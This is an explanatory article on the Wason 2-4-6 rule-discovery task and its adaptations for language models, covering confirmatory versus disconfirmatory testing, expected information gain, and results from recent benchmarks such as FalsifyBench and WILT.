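# Testing whether language models can discover hidden rules by choosing their own experiments

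## The rule-discovery task and the experiment it comes from

A rule-discovery task is a reasoning test in which a player must work out a hidden rule by proposing examples and learning whether each one fits. The psychologist Peter Wason published the best-known version in 1960, in which university students proposed sets of three numbers. Since 2024, researchers have rebuilt the task for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Laboratories now use these models in scientific work, and the task is an inexpensive way to test whether a model can choose its own experiments and drop an idea when the results contradict it.

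In one example game, the hidden rule is "any three ascending numbers". The player doesn't know the rule but sees one triple that fits it, 2-4-6, called the starting example. The player guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8-10-12. This is a confirmatory test because the triple fits the guess. The answer is yes, but this only weakly supports the guess, because many other rules also allow 8-10-12. The player then tries a disconfirmatory test, 1-3-5, which does not fit the guess because the numbers are odd. The answer is yes again, so the guess must be wrong. A result that the current guess cannot explain is called a falsification. The player changes the guess to "any numbers going up by two", tests 1-4-9, gets another yes, and revises the guess to "any three ascending numbers". The next test, 9-4-1, gets the first no, as the new guess predicts. The player then states the rule correctly.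 One complete game like this is called an episode.

### Wason's students

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told them that 2-4-6 conformed to a simple rule about the relation between three numbers, and that the rule had nothing to do with their absolute size, which excluded rules such as "all numbers above 50". The students wrote triples on a record sheet, each with the reason for choosing it, and after each one he said whether it conformed. He asked them to use as few triples as possible and to announce a rule only once they felt "highly confident". If the rule was wrong, Wason said so and the student carried on. A session ended when the student found the rule, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

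The task is difficult mainly because of the choice of rule. Nearly every idea that 2-4-6 suggests (consecutive even numbers, steps of two, multiples of the first number) is a special case of ascending order, so a student who tests only triples that fit such an idea will always be told yes. Earlier experiments made this kind of mistake easier to notice. In the 1950s, Jerome Bruner and colleagues laid out 81 cards in front of their subjects. A person who thought the answer was "red circles" when it was "red figures" had only nine red circles to pick, and could see the red squares and crosses that hinted at the broader rule. In the number task, the supply of triples is unlimited and the alternatives aren't displayed.

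The record of one 19-year-old first-year student shows how this went. She tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard yes each time, and announced that each number is two more than the one before. This was wrong, so she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two. This was also wrong. After trying 3-10-17 and 0-3-6, she announced that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, which is nearly the same rule in different words. She then got her first no, for 12-8-4, and made a fourth wrong announcement, that the same number is always added. After that she tried 1-4-9, giving as her reason "any three numbers in order of magnitude", and solved the problem in her seventeenth minute.

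Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Ten of the 22 got it right on their second attempt, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule. Wason was interested in how the students had approached the task, and he needed their written reasons to study that.

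Wason compared each reason a participant gave with the triple it was written for and with every later triple, up to the first announcement of a rule. He counted the triples that were incompatible with the reason and those that were compatible. Dividing the first count by the second gives what is now called the I:C ratio, which is higher when a participant does more disconfirmatory testing. It averaged 1.79 for the six participants whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the 22 whose first rule was wrong. Of those 22, 15 had written no incompatible triples. The successful six wrote an average of 8 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 3.68 for the 22.

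The gap is large, but it rests on six people, and the ratio is an imperfect measure of whether students tried to refute their ideas. Wason compared each reason with all the later triples, so a student who changed ideas often would score high even if she never tried to refute one. The students' behaviour after a wrong announcement is harder to explain away. In more than half of those cases, the student's next triple still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared this to magic, where people blame a failure on how the spell was pronounced and never on the spell itself.

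Wason considered whether number-series puzzles, which teach people that a sequence has one right continuation, had led the students to take their first idea for the only possible one. He allowed that this might explain the 13 who announced a single wrong rule, but it could hardly explain the nine who announced two or more, since they had already learned that an obvious rule could be wrong. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when the situation does not look scientific. Psychologists came to call this pattern confirmation bias. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha complicated that reading by showing that confirmatory tests can also refute a guess if the guess is too broad.

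### Choosing the evidence and receiving it

In most other tests of whether language models can find rules, the designers pick the examples, and the model reads them and answers. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this passive reasoning in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, meaning that the question contains everything the model needs. In active reasoning, the model starts with part of the information and has to get the rest by interacting with an outside source. The first two editions of the ARC-AGI puzzles are passive. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

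*Hero's Journey*, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), is a more elaborate passive test. It gives a model accounts of past adventurers who beat various guardians with various weapons. The model has to infer which guardian traits call for which weapon, then act on that. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) still classifies the benchmark as passive rule learning because the evidence is fixed before the model starts.

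There is a good argument for choosing the demonstrations for the player, as Zheng and colleagues do, so that together they contain enough information to recover the rule. When a player explores freely, several rules may still fit everything it has seen, so a right answer may be luck and a wrong one may be reasonable given the evidence. But a rule-discovery game is also meant to test whether the player gathers enough evidence to tell those rules apart. A student who announces "steps of two" after three confirmatory triples has drawn a fair conclusion from poor evidence, but she chose that evidence herself. The drawback is that one score now combines two abilities, gathering evidence and interpreting it, and you can't tell from a low score alone which of them failed.

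Markant and Gureckis (2014) argue in *Is it better to select or to receive?* that people who select their own observations base their choices on their current hypothesis, and that this can help them more than watching someone else's selections would. The blicket detector allows a clean comparison between selecting observations and receiving them. It is a machine that switches on when the player places the right object or combination of objects on it. Developmental psychologists invented it to study causal reasoning in children, and GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*.

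Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a version with four objects to 306 adults. A third chose what to put on the machine. Another third watched the tests of a partner from the first group, so they saw the same evidence. When the machine needed all of the active objects at once (the AND rule), 69% of the choosers named the right set, compared with 45% of the watchers. The remaining third proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of a partner's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded. Samiei and colleagues take this to mean that choosing helps because people see the answer to the question they asked. That seems plausible, although people who propose one test and see the result of another may also just be confused.

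The six language models in the study played only the version with free choice, so the study doesn't show whether models benefit from choosing as people do. Their performance varied widely. GPT-5, a reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers), found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 AND episodes, a higher success rate than people's (34 of 51). DeepSeek-chat, which does not reason at length before answering, found both in only one episode.

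### A small model of science

Wason himself compared the task to science. Making up a triple corresponds to running an experiment, the yes or no answer is its result, and a wrong announcement is an inference from uncontrolled data. He linked the attitude the task demands to Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute its own hypotheses. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) compare a player stuck on "steps of two" to scientists working with an accepted theory, which can turn out to be a special case of a broader one, as Newtonian mechanics did within relativity.

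Wason pointed out that real life, unlike his game, has no authority to say whether an inference is correct. The game's answers also contain no measurement error, and the player knows from the start that a simple rule exists. Because the game removes so much of what makes research hard, doing well at it is fairly weak evidence that a person or model would make a good scientist, while doing badly is more worrying.

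### Other games, and what each version has to settle

Two more games share this structure. In Eleusis, a card game that Robert Abbott designed in the 1950s, one player invents a secret rule about which cards may be played, and the others discover it by playing cards and seeing which are accepted. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published a single-player version for language models in 2026. In Zendo, the player builds small arrangements of coloured pieces and learns whether each one follows the rule. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, describes the arrangements to language models in text, while *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses rendered 3D images.

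Anyone who builds such a game has to settle six things, and the published versions settle them differently:

- The hidden rule. It can be a property of numbers, a category such as "animals" (the kind that Bertolazzi and colleagues use), or, in Eleusis, a pattern that depends on the cards already accepted.
- The starting example. Jhaveri and colleagues pick triples that fit four different rules at once, so that the first idea is often wrong. *Playing ZendoWorld* starts the player with two scenes, one that fits and one that does not.
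- The permitted moves. Wason's students mixed tests and announcements as they pleased, whereas the models in *Failing to Falsify* must alternate between a guess and a test. An Eleusis player holds twelve cards and may find that the card it needs is not among them.
- The feedback. Every version gives a yes or no on tests, or something equivalent. On guesses, Wason told his students whether they were right, Jhaveri and colleagues tell the model nothing, and ZendoWorld answers a wrong guess with a counterexample, a scene on which the guess and the hidden rule disagree. Somebody also has to act as judge and decide whether a test fits or a guess is correct. That was Wason's own job in 1960, and with language models it often falls to a program or another model.
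- The ending. It may come with a correct guess, when time or turns run out, or after a set number of turns regardless of what the player has found.
- The scoring. Researchers may count solved episodes, count turns, or deduct points for wrong guesses. Some also grade the tests themselves, by the I:C ratio or by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a test would bring across the rules still possible.

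Different scoring methods can lead to different verdicts on the same play. Jhaveri and colleagues count an episode as solved if any of the model's guesses matches the hidden rule, so a model that guesses the rule at turn 10 and abandons it at turn 11 still passes. In the Eleusis benchmark, a model loses a point for every turn it waits to state the right rule after finding it.

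## Which tests can show that a guess is wrong

The I:C ratio counts every disconfirmatory test in a player's favour. That is fair only if disconfirmatory tests are the ones that expose wrong guesses, and in many games they aren't. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that psychologists had used "seeking disconfirmation" to mean both testing items that you expect to get a "no" and testing the items most likely to prove you wrong. The two are the same in Wason's task only because of the rule he chose.

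Klayman and Ha proposed a more neutral name for Wason's students' reliance on confirmatory tests, the positive test strategy. Students can use this strategy without wanting to protect their guess. A student who tests 8-10-12 may be willing to hear no, but the triple fits Wason's rule, so the answer can only be yes.

### Five ways a guess can relate to the rule

The guess and the hidden rule each define a set of triples. A test shows that the guess is wrong if its triple is in one set but not the other. Whether such triples exist, and whether they lie inside or outside the guess, depends on how the two sets overlap. The table shows the possibilities for the guess "numbers going up by two".

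| Relation | Example of a hidden rule | Confirmatory tests | Disconfirmatory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Numbers going up by two | Always yes; cannot falsify | Always no; cannot falsify |
| Guess narrower than rule | Any ascending numbers | Always yes; cannot falsify | A yes falsifies (2-4-7) |
| Guess broader than rule | Consecutive even numbers | A no falsifies (1-3-5) | Always no; cannot falsify |
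| Partial overlap | Three even numbers | A no falsifies (1-3-5) | A yes falsifies (4-6-2) |
| Disjoint | Descending numbers | Always no; every test falsifies | A yes falsifies (9-4-1) |

In Wason's game the guess is narrower than the rule, so every triple that fits the guess gets a yes. To show that the guess is wrong, the player has to test a triple that ascends but doesn't fit the guess. A triple that fits neither the guess nor the rule, such as 9-4-1, can't show this, because it gets a no, as the guess predicts.

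When a guess is too broad, the reverse is true, and only a triple that fits the guess can show that it is wrong. Suppose the guess is "numbers that go up by two" and the rule is "consecutive even numbers". Any triple that breaks the guess also breaks the rule. A player who had read Wason and tested only triples that break the guess might try 1-4-9, 7-7-7 and 3-2-1, hear "no" each time, and grow confident in a wrong answer. A triple such as 1-3-5, which goes up by two but breaks the rule, would reveal the mistake. In general, confirmatory tests check whether fitting the guess is enough to fit the rule, and disconfirmatory tests check whether it is necessary, so a correct guess has to pass both.

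When the sets partly overlap, the guess is both too broad and too narrow. Either kind of test can show that it is wrong, but the results require different corrections. If the guess is that the numbers go up by two, a no to 1-3-5 means that going up by two is not enough, while a yes to 4-6-2 means that it is not necessary. In the 2-4-6 task, the sets cannot be disjoint if the guess fits the starting example, because that triple belongs to both. But players sometimes lose track of the examples, and Bertolazzi and colleagues, who label each test in their word game with these relations, found some disjoint guesses.

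If the guess is identical to the rule, no test can falsify it, but no number of tests can prove it either, because there are infinitely many triples. The player therefore can't tell from a run of correct predictions whether the guess is right or whether they have tested only the kind of triple, fitting the guess or not fitting it, that can't expose the error.

### Expected information gain

Hoenkamp (1989), in *'Confirmation bias' in rule discovery and the principle of maximum entropy*, compared tests by how much information they provide. Hoenkamp argued against choosing the test most likely to falsify a guess, because scientists who get a contrary result usually repair their theory instead of abandoning it, and to repair it they need to know where it fails.

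The usual measure is expected information gain. It requires a list of the rules that are still possible and a probability for each. The player's uncertainty, which information theorists call entropy, is

U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of rule i. Four equally likely rules give 2 bits of uncertainty, two give 1 bit, and one certain rule gives 0. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it:

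EIG = U(before) − [P(yes) × U(after a yes) + P(no) × U(after a no)]

A yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit of information. If every rule gives a definite answer for every item, a test reaches that maximum when the player thinks yes and no are equally likely.

Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6 a player considers four rules, all equally likely:

- A: even numbers rising by two
- B: all numbers even
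- C: ascending numbers
- D: equal gaps between neighbours, whether the numbers rise or fall

The next table gives the answer to each of five tests under each rule.

| Test | A | B | C | D | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| 6-4-2 | no | yes | no | yes | 1 bit |
| 1-2-3 | no | no | yes | yes | 1 bit |
| 9-4-1 | no | no | no | no | 0 bits |
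| 1-5-20 | no | no | yes | no | 0.81 bits |

The triple 8-10-12 fits all four rules, so the player can predict the answer "yes" and learns nothing from it. The triple 9-4-1 fits none of them, so the answer "no" is just as predictable. If the current guess is A, then 9-4-1 still counts as a disconfirmatory test and raises the player's I:C ratio, even though the player learns nothing from it. The two useful tests are 6-4-2 and 1-2-3. For each, either answer rules out two of the four rules, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.

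Testing both 6-4-2 and 1-2-3 identifies the rule. If both answers are no, the rule is A. If only 6-4-2 gets a yes, it is B; if only 1-2-3 does, it is C; and if both do, it is D.

The player's guess doesn't affect this calculation, but it determines which tests count as confirmatory. Every triple that fits A also fits B, C and D, so a player who guesses A gains 0 bits from any confirmatory test, which is the trap in Wason's task. A player who guesses C can learn from confirmatory tests. The test 1-5-20 has a one in four chance of a yes, which would leave only C, and a three in four chance of a no, which would leave A, B and D and 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. The triple 1-2-3 is also confirmatory for C, and it gains 1 bit.

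Hoenkamp's distinction matters when choosing between these last two tests. A player who only wants to refute C should choose 1-5-20, because it has a 75% chance of doing so, against 50% for 1-2-3. But 1-2-3 is the better choice for finding the rule.

These figures depend on the list of rules and their probabilities. If the player adds a fifth equally likely rule, "any three numbers", the value of 9-4-1 rises from 0 to 0.72 bits, because a yes is now possible. If the player keeps the four rules but gives A a 70% chance and the others 10% each, the value of 6-4-2 falls from 1 bit to 0.72. Anyone who grades a player's tests this way has to choose a list first, and a sensible test can look worthless if the list omits the rule the player had in mind. *Playing ZendoWorld* chose such a list, then found that its vision-language agents chose less informative scenes than a random generator.

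### The case for confirmatory testing

A player who can't write out such a list needs a rule of thumb. Klayman and Ha argued that confirmatory testing is a good one. Their argument depends on how common things are. Suppose a disease affects 100 people in 10,000, and a doctor's guess about who has it also picks out 100 people, 50 of them correctly. If the doctor runs a confirmatory test by examining someone the guess picks out, the chance of finding a healthy person, and so falsifying the guess, is 50%. If the doctor instead examines one of the other 9,900 people, the chance of finding one of the 50 missed patients is about 0.5%, so the confirmatory test is 99 times as likely to expose the error.

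The general relation is

false positives = 1 − r/g + false negatives × (1 − g)/g

Here r is the share of all items that fit the rule, and g is the share that fit the guess. "False positives" is the chance that a randomly chosen item inside the guess fails the rule, so it is the chance that a confirmatory test falsifies the guess. "False negatives" is the chance that a randomly chosen item outside the guess fits the rule, so it is the chance that a disconfirmatory test falsifies the guess. If the guess covers as many items as the rule, r equals g and the first two terms cancel. Confirmatory tests are then more likely to falsify the guess whenever the rule covers fewer than half of the items.

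Klayman and Ha thought that both conditions usually hold outside the laboratory. People rarely take a guess seriously if it predicts the thing they want to explain far too often or far too seldom, and the things they want to explain tend to be rare. When a property is common, people often try to explain its absence instead. If 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would probably look for what makes the other 20% immune. The conclusion also holds when answers are unreliable, provided that the tester allows for the error that even the best possible rule would leave.

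The harm a mistake does can matter more than how often it happens. An employer who fears hiring an incompetent person more than missing a good one should check the people who fit the hiring criteria, which is confirmatory testing. With a dangerous infectious disease, missing a case is the worse error, so a doctor has reason to examine people who seem healthy.

This analysis concerns a single guess. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, asked instead how a player can quickly find the right rule among many. The best test is an item that fits half of the remaining rules, as in twenty questions. A player who could keep all of those rules in mind would have no reason to favour items that fit their own guess, but people can keep only a few in mind. Suppose that ten rules remain, that each rule independently fits a tenth of all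 items, and that the player has thought of only one rule. On average, a random item fits one of the ten rules, while an item chosen to fit the known rule fits nearly two. That is closer to the ideal of five, so the player gets a better test without having to know the other nine rules.

In this simple model, the benefit shrinks quickly as the number of rules grows. With a hundred rules, choosing an item that fits the known one raises the average number of rules the item fits from 10 to only about 11, far short of the ideal of 50. Navarro and Perfors say only that confirmatory testing counteracts the surplus of "no" answers better than most other strategies would. Their argument supports it as a default when the player knows little, and weakens as the player rules out alternatives or thinks of more of them.

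The argument also depends on most rules covering few items. Logic alone doesn't guarantee this, because every rule has an opposite that covers everything else, so the average conceivable rule covers exactly half of the items. Navarro and Perfors explain the tendency towards small rules by proposing that a category seems natural when its members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The members of a small group can be unusually alike by chance, but a large group contains so many pairs that their average similarity is unremarkable. They checked this on people's similarity ratings for 15 kinship terms, which allow 32,768 possible groups. When they kept every group whose members were even slightly more alike than they were like outsiders, the average group had 7.58 terms, about half of the 15, so small groups were not favoured. When they required a larger difference, only the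 smaller groups qualified.

Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, proved a stronger result for a narrower case. If each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event in a sequence, confirmatory testing is optimal, whether the aim is to gain information or to falsify the current guess. For information gain, this is because asking about the most likely event comes as close to a 50:50 question as the player can get, since the other events share the remaining probability. The proof doesn't apply to 2-4-6, where each rule allows many triples.

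People's choices can look quite good by this standard. In *Active inference in concept learning*, Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan (2001) showed 29 students a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fitted a hidden rule and let them test one more. When the examples were 81, 25, 4 and 36, the most informative tests were other square numbers, and 20 of the 29 students chose one. When they were 60, 80, 10 and 30, another multiple of ten was the choice of 21 students, and five tested an odd multiple of five, which separates "multiples of ten" from "multiples of five". When they were 16, 23, 19 and 20, the most informative tests were numbers just outside that range, and most students chose one.

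Confirmatory tests came close to the maximum information gain on the trials with squares and multiples because Nelson and colleagues had added some 50,000 "exception" rules to their model of the students' beliefs, such as a familiar rule with a few numbers missing. Without such exceptions, testing another square number should get a predictable yes. When the model left them out, information gain did not predict the students' choices well. The students may have had such exceptions in mind, but the conclusion that they tested efficiently depends on that assumption. They also had only one test each, so the experiment can't show whether they would have changed their approach after a series of yeses.

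### Why the default fails on 2-4-6

Wason's rule meets one of Klayman and Ha's two conditions. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders and only one ascends, so the rule covers about a sixth of all triples. The argument fails because the guess is so small. "Numbers going up by two" covers a tiny share of triples, all of them inside the rule. The false-positive rate is therefore zero, while a random triple from outside the guess has about a one in six chance of getting a yes, which would falsify the guess. Four random triples would have had slightly better than even odds of exposing the error. Students whose first announced rule was wrong had written nearly four triples on average, but mostly ones that fit their guesses.

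Wason set this up on purpose. His students couldn't know that they were in the one situation where their usual method never works, so it seems harsh to call their first few tests irrational. Their habit of testing more triples that fit a guess he had just rejected is harder to defend. By then they knew that the guess was wrong and that every triple they had tried that fit it had passed, which is what happens when a guess is too narrow.

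Hoenkamp reaches the same conclusion about Wason's set-up. A test provides the most information when yes and no are about equally likely, so confirmatory tests are better only if the chance of a yes is closer to one half for triples that fit the guess than for triples that don't. In Wason's game, a triple that fits the guess is certain to get a yes. The same analysis shows where disconfirmatory testing fails. Michael and Margaret Gorman used two very broad rules, "at least one even number" and "no two numbers the same", and found that even people who were encouraged to disconfirm did not discover them. A disconfirmatory test soon refutes a narrow guess, but because almost any triple fits such rules, nearly all the next tests get a yes too. The player has to find one of the rare triples that get a no to learn what the rule excludes.

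Successful players often begin with confirmatory tests and turn to disconfirmatory ones later. Hoenkamp explained the switch by supposing that confirmed items drop out of the pool, so the share of fitting items among the rest falls. This explanation works for a small pool but hardly at all for an infinite one. I think Navarro and Perfors have a better explanation, which is that once few enough rules survive to keep in mind, the player can start choosing tests that split the remaining rules in half.

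In *Dynamics of Rule Induction by Making Queries*, Ginzburg and Sejnowski (1996) likewise gave up looking for one dominant strategy. They studied how people move between strategies, using Bayesian estimates of the information in each query.

People can also solve the task without trying to disconfirm anything. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who kept Wason's rule but called ascending triples "DAX" and all others "MED", so that nobody was told "no". People succeeded much more often, although they made even fewer disconfirmatory tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran confirmatory tests on each. A triple that someone expects to be MED also falls outside their guess about DAX. These people would have scored poorly on the I:C ratio.

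The student whose record appears in the previous section did something similar. According to her reasons, which Hoenkamp reprints, she wrote 14-16-18 to test "even numbers in order of magnitude", and then 1-3-5 to test whether each number is two more than the one before. The yes to 1-3-5 refuted her idea about even numbers, but she had chosen the triple because it fitted her next idea. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (Farris and Revlin, 1989) proposed that people reason counterfactually, roughly by supposing that the guess is false and testing what would then be true. *Another look at eliminative and enumerative behaviour in a conceptual task* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) preferred a repeated version of this strategy to Klayman and Ha's account. We can't easily separate these explanations using a list of triples, since the same triple may be an attempt to refute one guess or to support another.

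*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) adds a practical objection to choosing tests by information gain alone. In its system, a language model proposes rules for sets of numbers as small programs, and Bayesian updating adjusts the probability of each. One version of the system picks the test with the highest approximate expected information gain, and another tests numbers that fit its best current guess. Information gain worked well on compound rules and rules with exceptions, where the system had to falsify guesses, but it did worse than expected on simple rules. The most diagnostic tests lay at the boundaries between rules, and their answers pushed the system towards regions where the language model wrote invalid or overly specific programs. Expected information gain measures how well a test separates the rules already proposed, but it doesn't account for the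 quality of the rules that the language model will propose next.

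## Choosing the hidden rule and the starting example

Wason's choice of rule and starting example made confirmatory tests nearly useless. Anyone who builds a new version of the task also has to choose a rule and a starting example, and these choices largely determine which kind of test will be useful.

For their test set, Jhaveri and colleagues wrote groups of four rules, picked triples that fit all four, and used each triple to start four episodes, each with a different hidden rule. A model that starts from 97-67-37 may have to find "all prime numbers", "all positive", "contains a prime" or "non-increasing" (no number is larger than the one before it). A model that makes the same first guess in all four episodes can be right in at most one.

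Suppose the model always guesses "descending numbers". The table shows how likely a random test is to falsify that guess under each hidden rule. It counts all triples of whole numbers from −99 to 100, the range from which Jhaveri and colleagues drew their examples.

| Hidden rule | Share of triples that fit | Chance that a confirmatory test falsifies | Chance that a disconfirmatory test falsifies |
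|---|---|---|---|
| All prime numbers | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| All positive | 12.5% | 88% | 13% |
| Contains a prime | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Non-increasing | 17% | 0% | 0.6% |

A model that guesses "descending numbers" when the rule is "all prime numbers" can discover its mistake by testing almost any descending triple, such as 9-6-3, because the answer will be no. If the rule is "non-increasing", every descending triple gets a yes, and only a triple with a repeated number, such as 5-5-2, can show that the guess is too narrow. This is harder than Wason's version, because about one in six random disconfirmatory tests would have worked there, compared with about one in 170 here. The model therefore has to think of trying repeated numbers.

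Models don't pick triples at random. A model that stays close to the starting example might test 89-53-11, which fits all four rules and so gets a yes whichever rule is hidden. A more detailed guess, such as "descending prime numbers", is also narrower than all four rules, so no confirmatory test can falsify it in any of the four episodes.

### How broad the rules are

A language model drafted these rules in ten sets of four. Jhaveri and colleagues had it replace rules that were too complicated or that concerned only one of the three numbers, which affected about a third of the sets. They then swapped one rule in each set for a rule that people had proposed in earlier studies of number patterns, such as "odd" or "cube". The test uses four of the ten sets, with five triples per set. Pairing each rule with each triple in its set gives 80 episodes.

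Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection but follow Wason's analysis because their hidden rules are "generally broad". Thirteen of the 16 test rules are broad, covering between 12% and 88% of triples. The other three are very narrow: "all prime numbers" covers 0.2%, "all end with 1" covers 0.1%, and "all cube numbers" covers fewer than one triple in 10,000. These three rules account for 15 of the 80 episodes. In those episodes, a model that starts with a broad guess should run confirmatory tests, but each such test lowers its I:C ratio and makes it look more biased.

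The important thing is how the hidden rule compares with the model's guess. If the guess is another rule from the same set, the two usually overlap only partly (20 of the 24 possible pairs do), so either kind of test can falsify the guess. Wason's trap arises when the model combines several features of the starting triple into one narrow guess.

### What the starting example suggests

Narrow guesses make sense when the examples are drawn at random from the concept. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) studies the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which others belong. Its Bayesian model of the player includes the size principle, which favours the smaller of two concepts that both fit. After 2 and 8, for instance, the model ranks "powers of two" above "even numbers", because two even numbers drawn at random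 would probably not both be powers of two.

One of the starting triples in the test set is −27, 8, 27. Between −99 and 100, there are 729 triples of cubes and seven million triples with at least one odd number. A random draw from the first group is about 9,600 times as likely to produce this triple as a draw from the second, so a player who applies the size principle will strongly favor cubes. But Jhaveri and colleagues drew the triple from those that fit all four of the rules they were using, then made each rule the hidden one equally often, so the triple gives no evidence about which of the four is hidden. The player's reasoning would be right if the triple had been drawn at random from those that fit the hidden rule. Wason's students were misled in a similar way, since a random ascending triple would rarely look as regular as 2-4-6.

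Bertolazzi and colleagues produce the same effect with words in FalsifyBench. They use WordNet, a database that groups English words into categories, each under a broader one. When the hidden rule is "animal", they pick a subcategory such as "vertebrate" and draw three words from it, for example "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis". The player never sees the subcategory's name, but the words suggest it or something narrower. Any other vertebrate the player tests will also get a yes.

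This method yielded 17,905 possible games. Many involved obscure vocabulary, so Bertolazzi and colleagues selected 100 by hand, with five hidden rules: "animal", "artifact", "body part", "food" and "plant". Half the starting words came from categories within four steps of the hidden rule (such as "bird") and half from deeper ones (such as "falcon"). A player who sees three falcons may have to guess "birds of prey", "birds" and "vertebrates", all of which are too narrow, before reaching "animal".

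The construction mostly worked as planned, since nearly all of the models held a guess that was too narrow on more than half of their test turns. But a model can also make its guess too broad, and then it needs a confirmatory test. In one game the hidden rule was "artifact" and the starting words were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". GPT-5.2-Chat broadened its guess sensibly at first, finding that capacitors fitted, then gears and springs, and that "happiness" and "freedom" did not. It then guessed "tangible physical objects", which is too broad. It should next have tested natural objects to see whether every physical object fitted. Five turns later it tried "rock", "tree" and "river" and was told no, but it then guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which is too narrow again. Later it tried ideas about letters and syllables, and it ran out of turns.

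"Artifact" was the hardest of the five rules. Most models solved between 0% and 30% of its games, whereas GPT-5.2-Chat solved every "animal" game. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that artifacts are too varied to generalise from easily, since they include churches, guitars and missiles. The word itself may also make the rule harder to guess, because few people would call a lamp an artifact, while players will eventually think of an everyday word like "animal".

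### Success by rule family

Jhaveri and colleagues also report success separately for ordering, parity, sign and number-property rules. The table shows the share of episodes that six reasoning models solved with the basic prompt.

| Model | Ordering | Parity | Sign | Number properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
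| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Every model did best on number properties, probably in part because of the breadth of the rules. Three of the family's five rules are the very narrow ones. These are easy because a player readily notices that three numbers are all cubes, for example, and if it starts with a broader guess, the first confirmatory test will almost certainly refute that guess. A model that solved only the episodes with narrow rules, and all of them, would score 0.60 on this family, and the four weakest models scored between 0.48 and 0.64. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92, solving 23 of 25 episodes, so it must have solved at least eight of the ten in which the rule was "contains a prime" or "at least one multiple of 3".

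Gemini scored 0.87 on parity but only 0.40 on sign, and breadth doesn't explain the gap. Each family has three rules, with a similar range of breadths: "all odd", "all positive" and "all negative" each cover about an eighth of triples, while "at least one odd" and "mixed signs" each cover at least three quarters. The prompt is a more likely cause, because it repeats Wason's warning against rules such as "all numbers above 50". "All positive" means "all numbers above 0", so the warning could lead a model to reject the right answer. The warning can't be the only cause, though, because Gemini's score on sign rules rose to 0.93 under another prompt that kept the warning but asked for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

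Habit may play a part too. A model that starts from 97-67-37 and never tries a negative number can't discover that the sign matters.

The samples are small, with 15 episodes each for the sign and parity scores. The family figures also give between one and five fewer solved episodes per model than the overall success rates in the same paper. The gap between number properties and the other families is too large for these problems to explain, but smaller gaps may not be.

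### Models that already know the puzzle

The 2-4-6 task appears in psychology textbooks and all over the internet. Bertolazzi and colleagues consider it very likely that the task is in language models' training data, which is one reason they switched to words. A model that recognises the puzzle can answer "any ascending numbers" without running any tests.

*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence that models do better on familiar puzzles. It tested models on several classic reasoning puzzles and on versions that psychologists had reworded to make them easier for people. The models generally did better on the classic versions, possibly because those were in their training data. The Wason puzzle in the study was the one about which cards or letters to turn over, not 2-4-6, so this evidence is only indirect.

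The simplest remedy is to change the rule. The test set of Jhaveri and colleagues contains neither the triple 2-4-6 nor the rule "ascending". *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) goes further and removes the starting example. Every episode opens with the same instructions, which give no hint about which of the 50 hidden rules applies, so a model cannot memorise which answer goes with which prompt. The model may test up to 30 triples before making its one guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, found 14 of the 50 rules. A model could still learn the list of rules if it leaked into training data, and Banatt and colleagues plan to add automatically generated rules.

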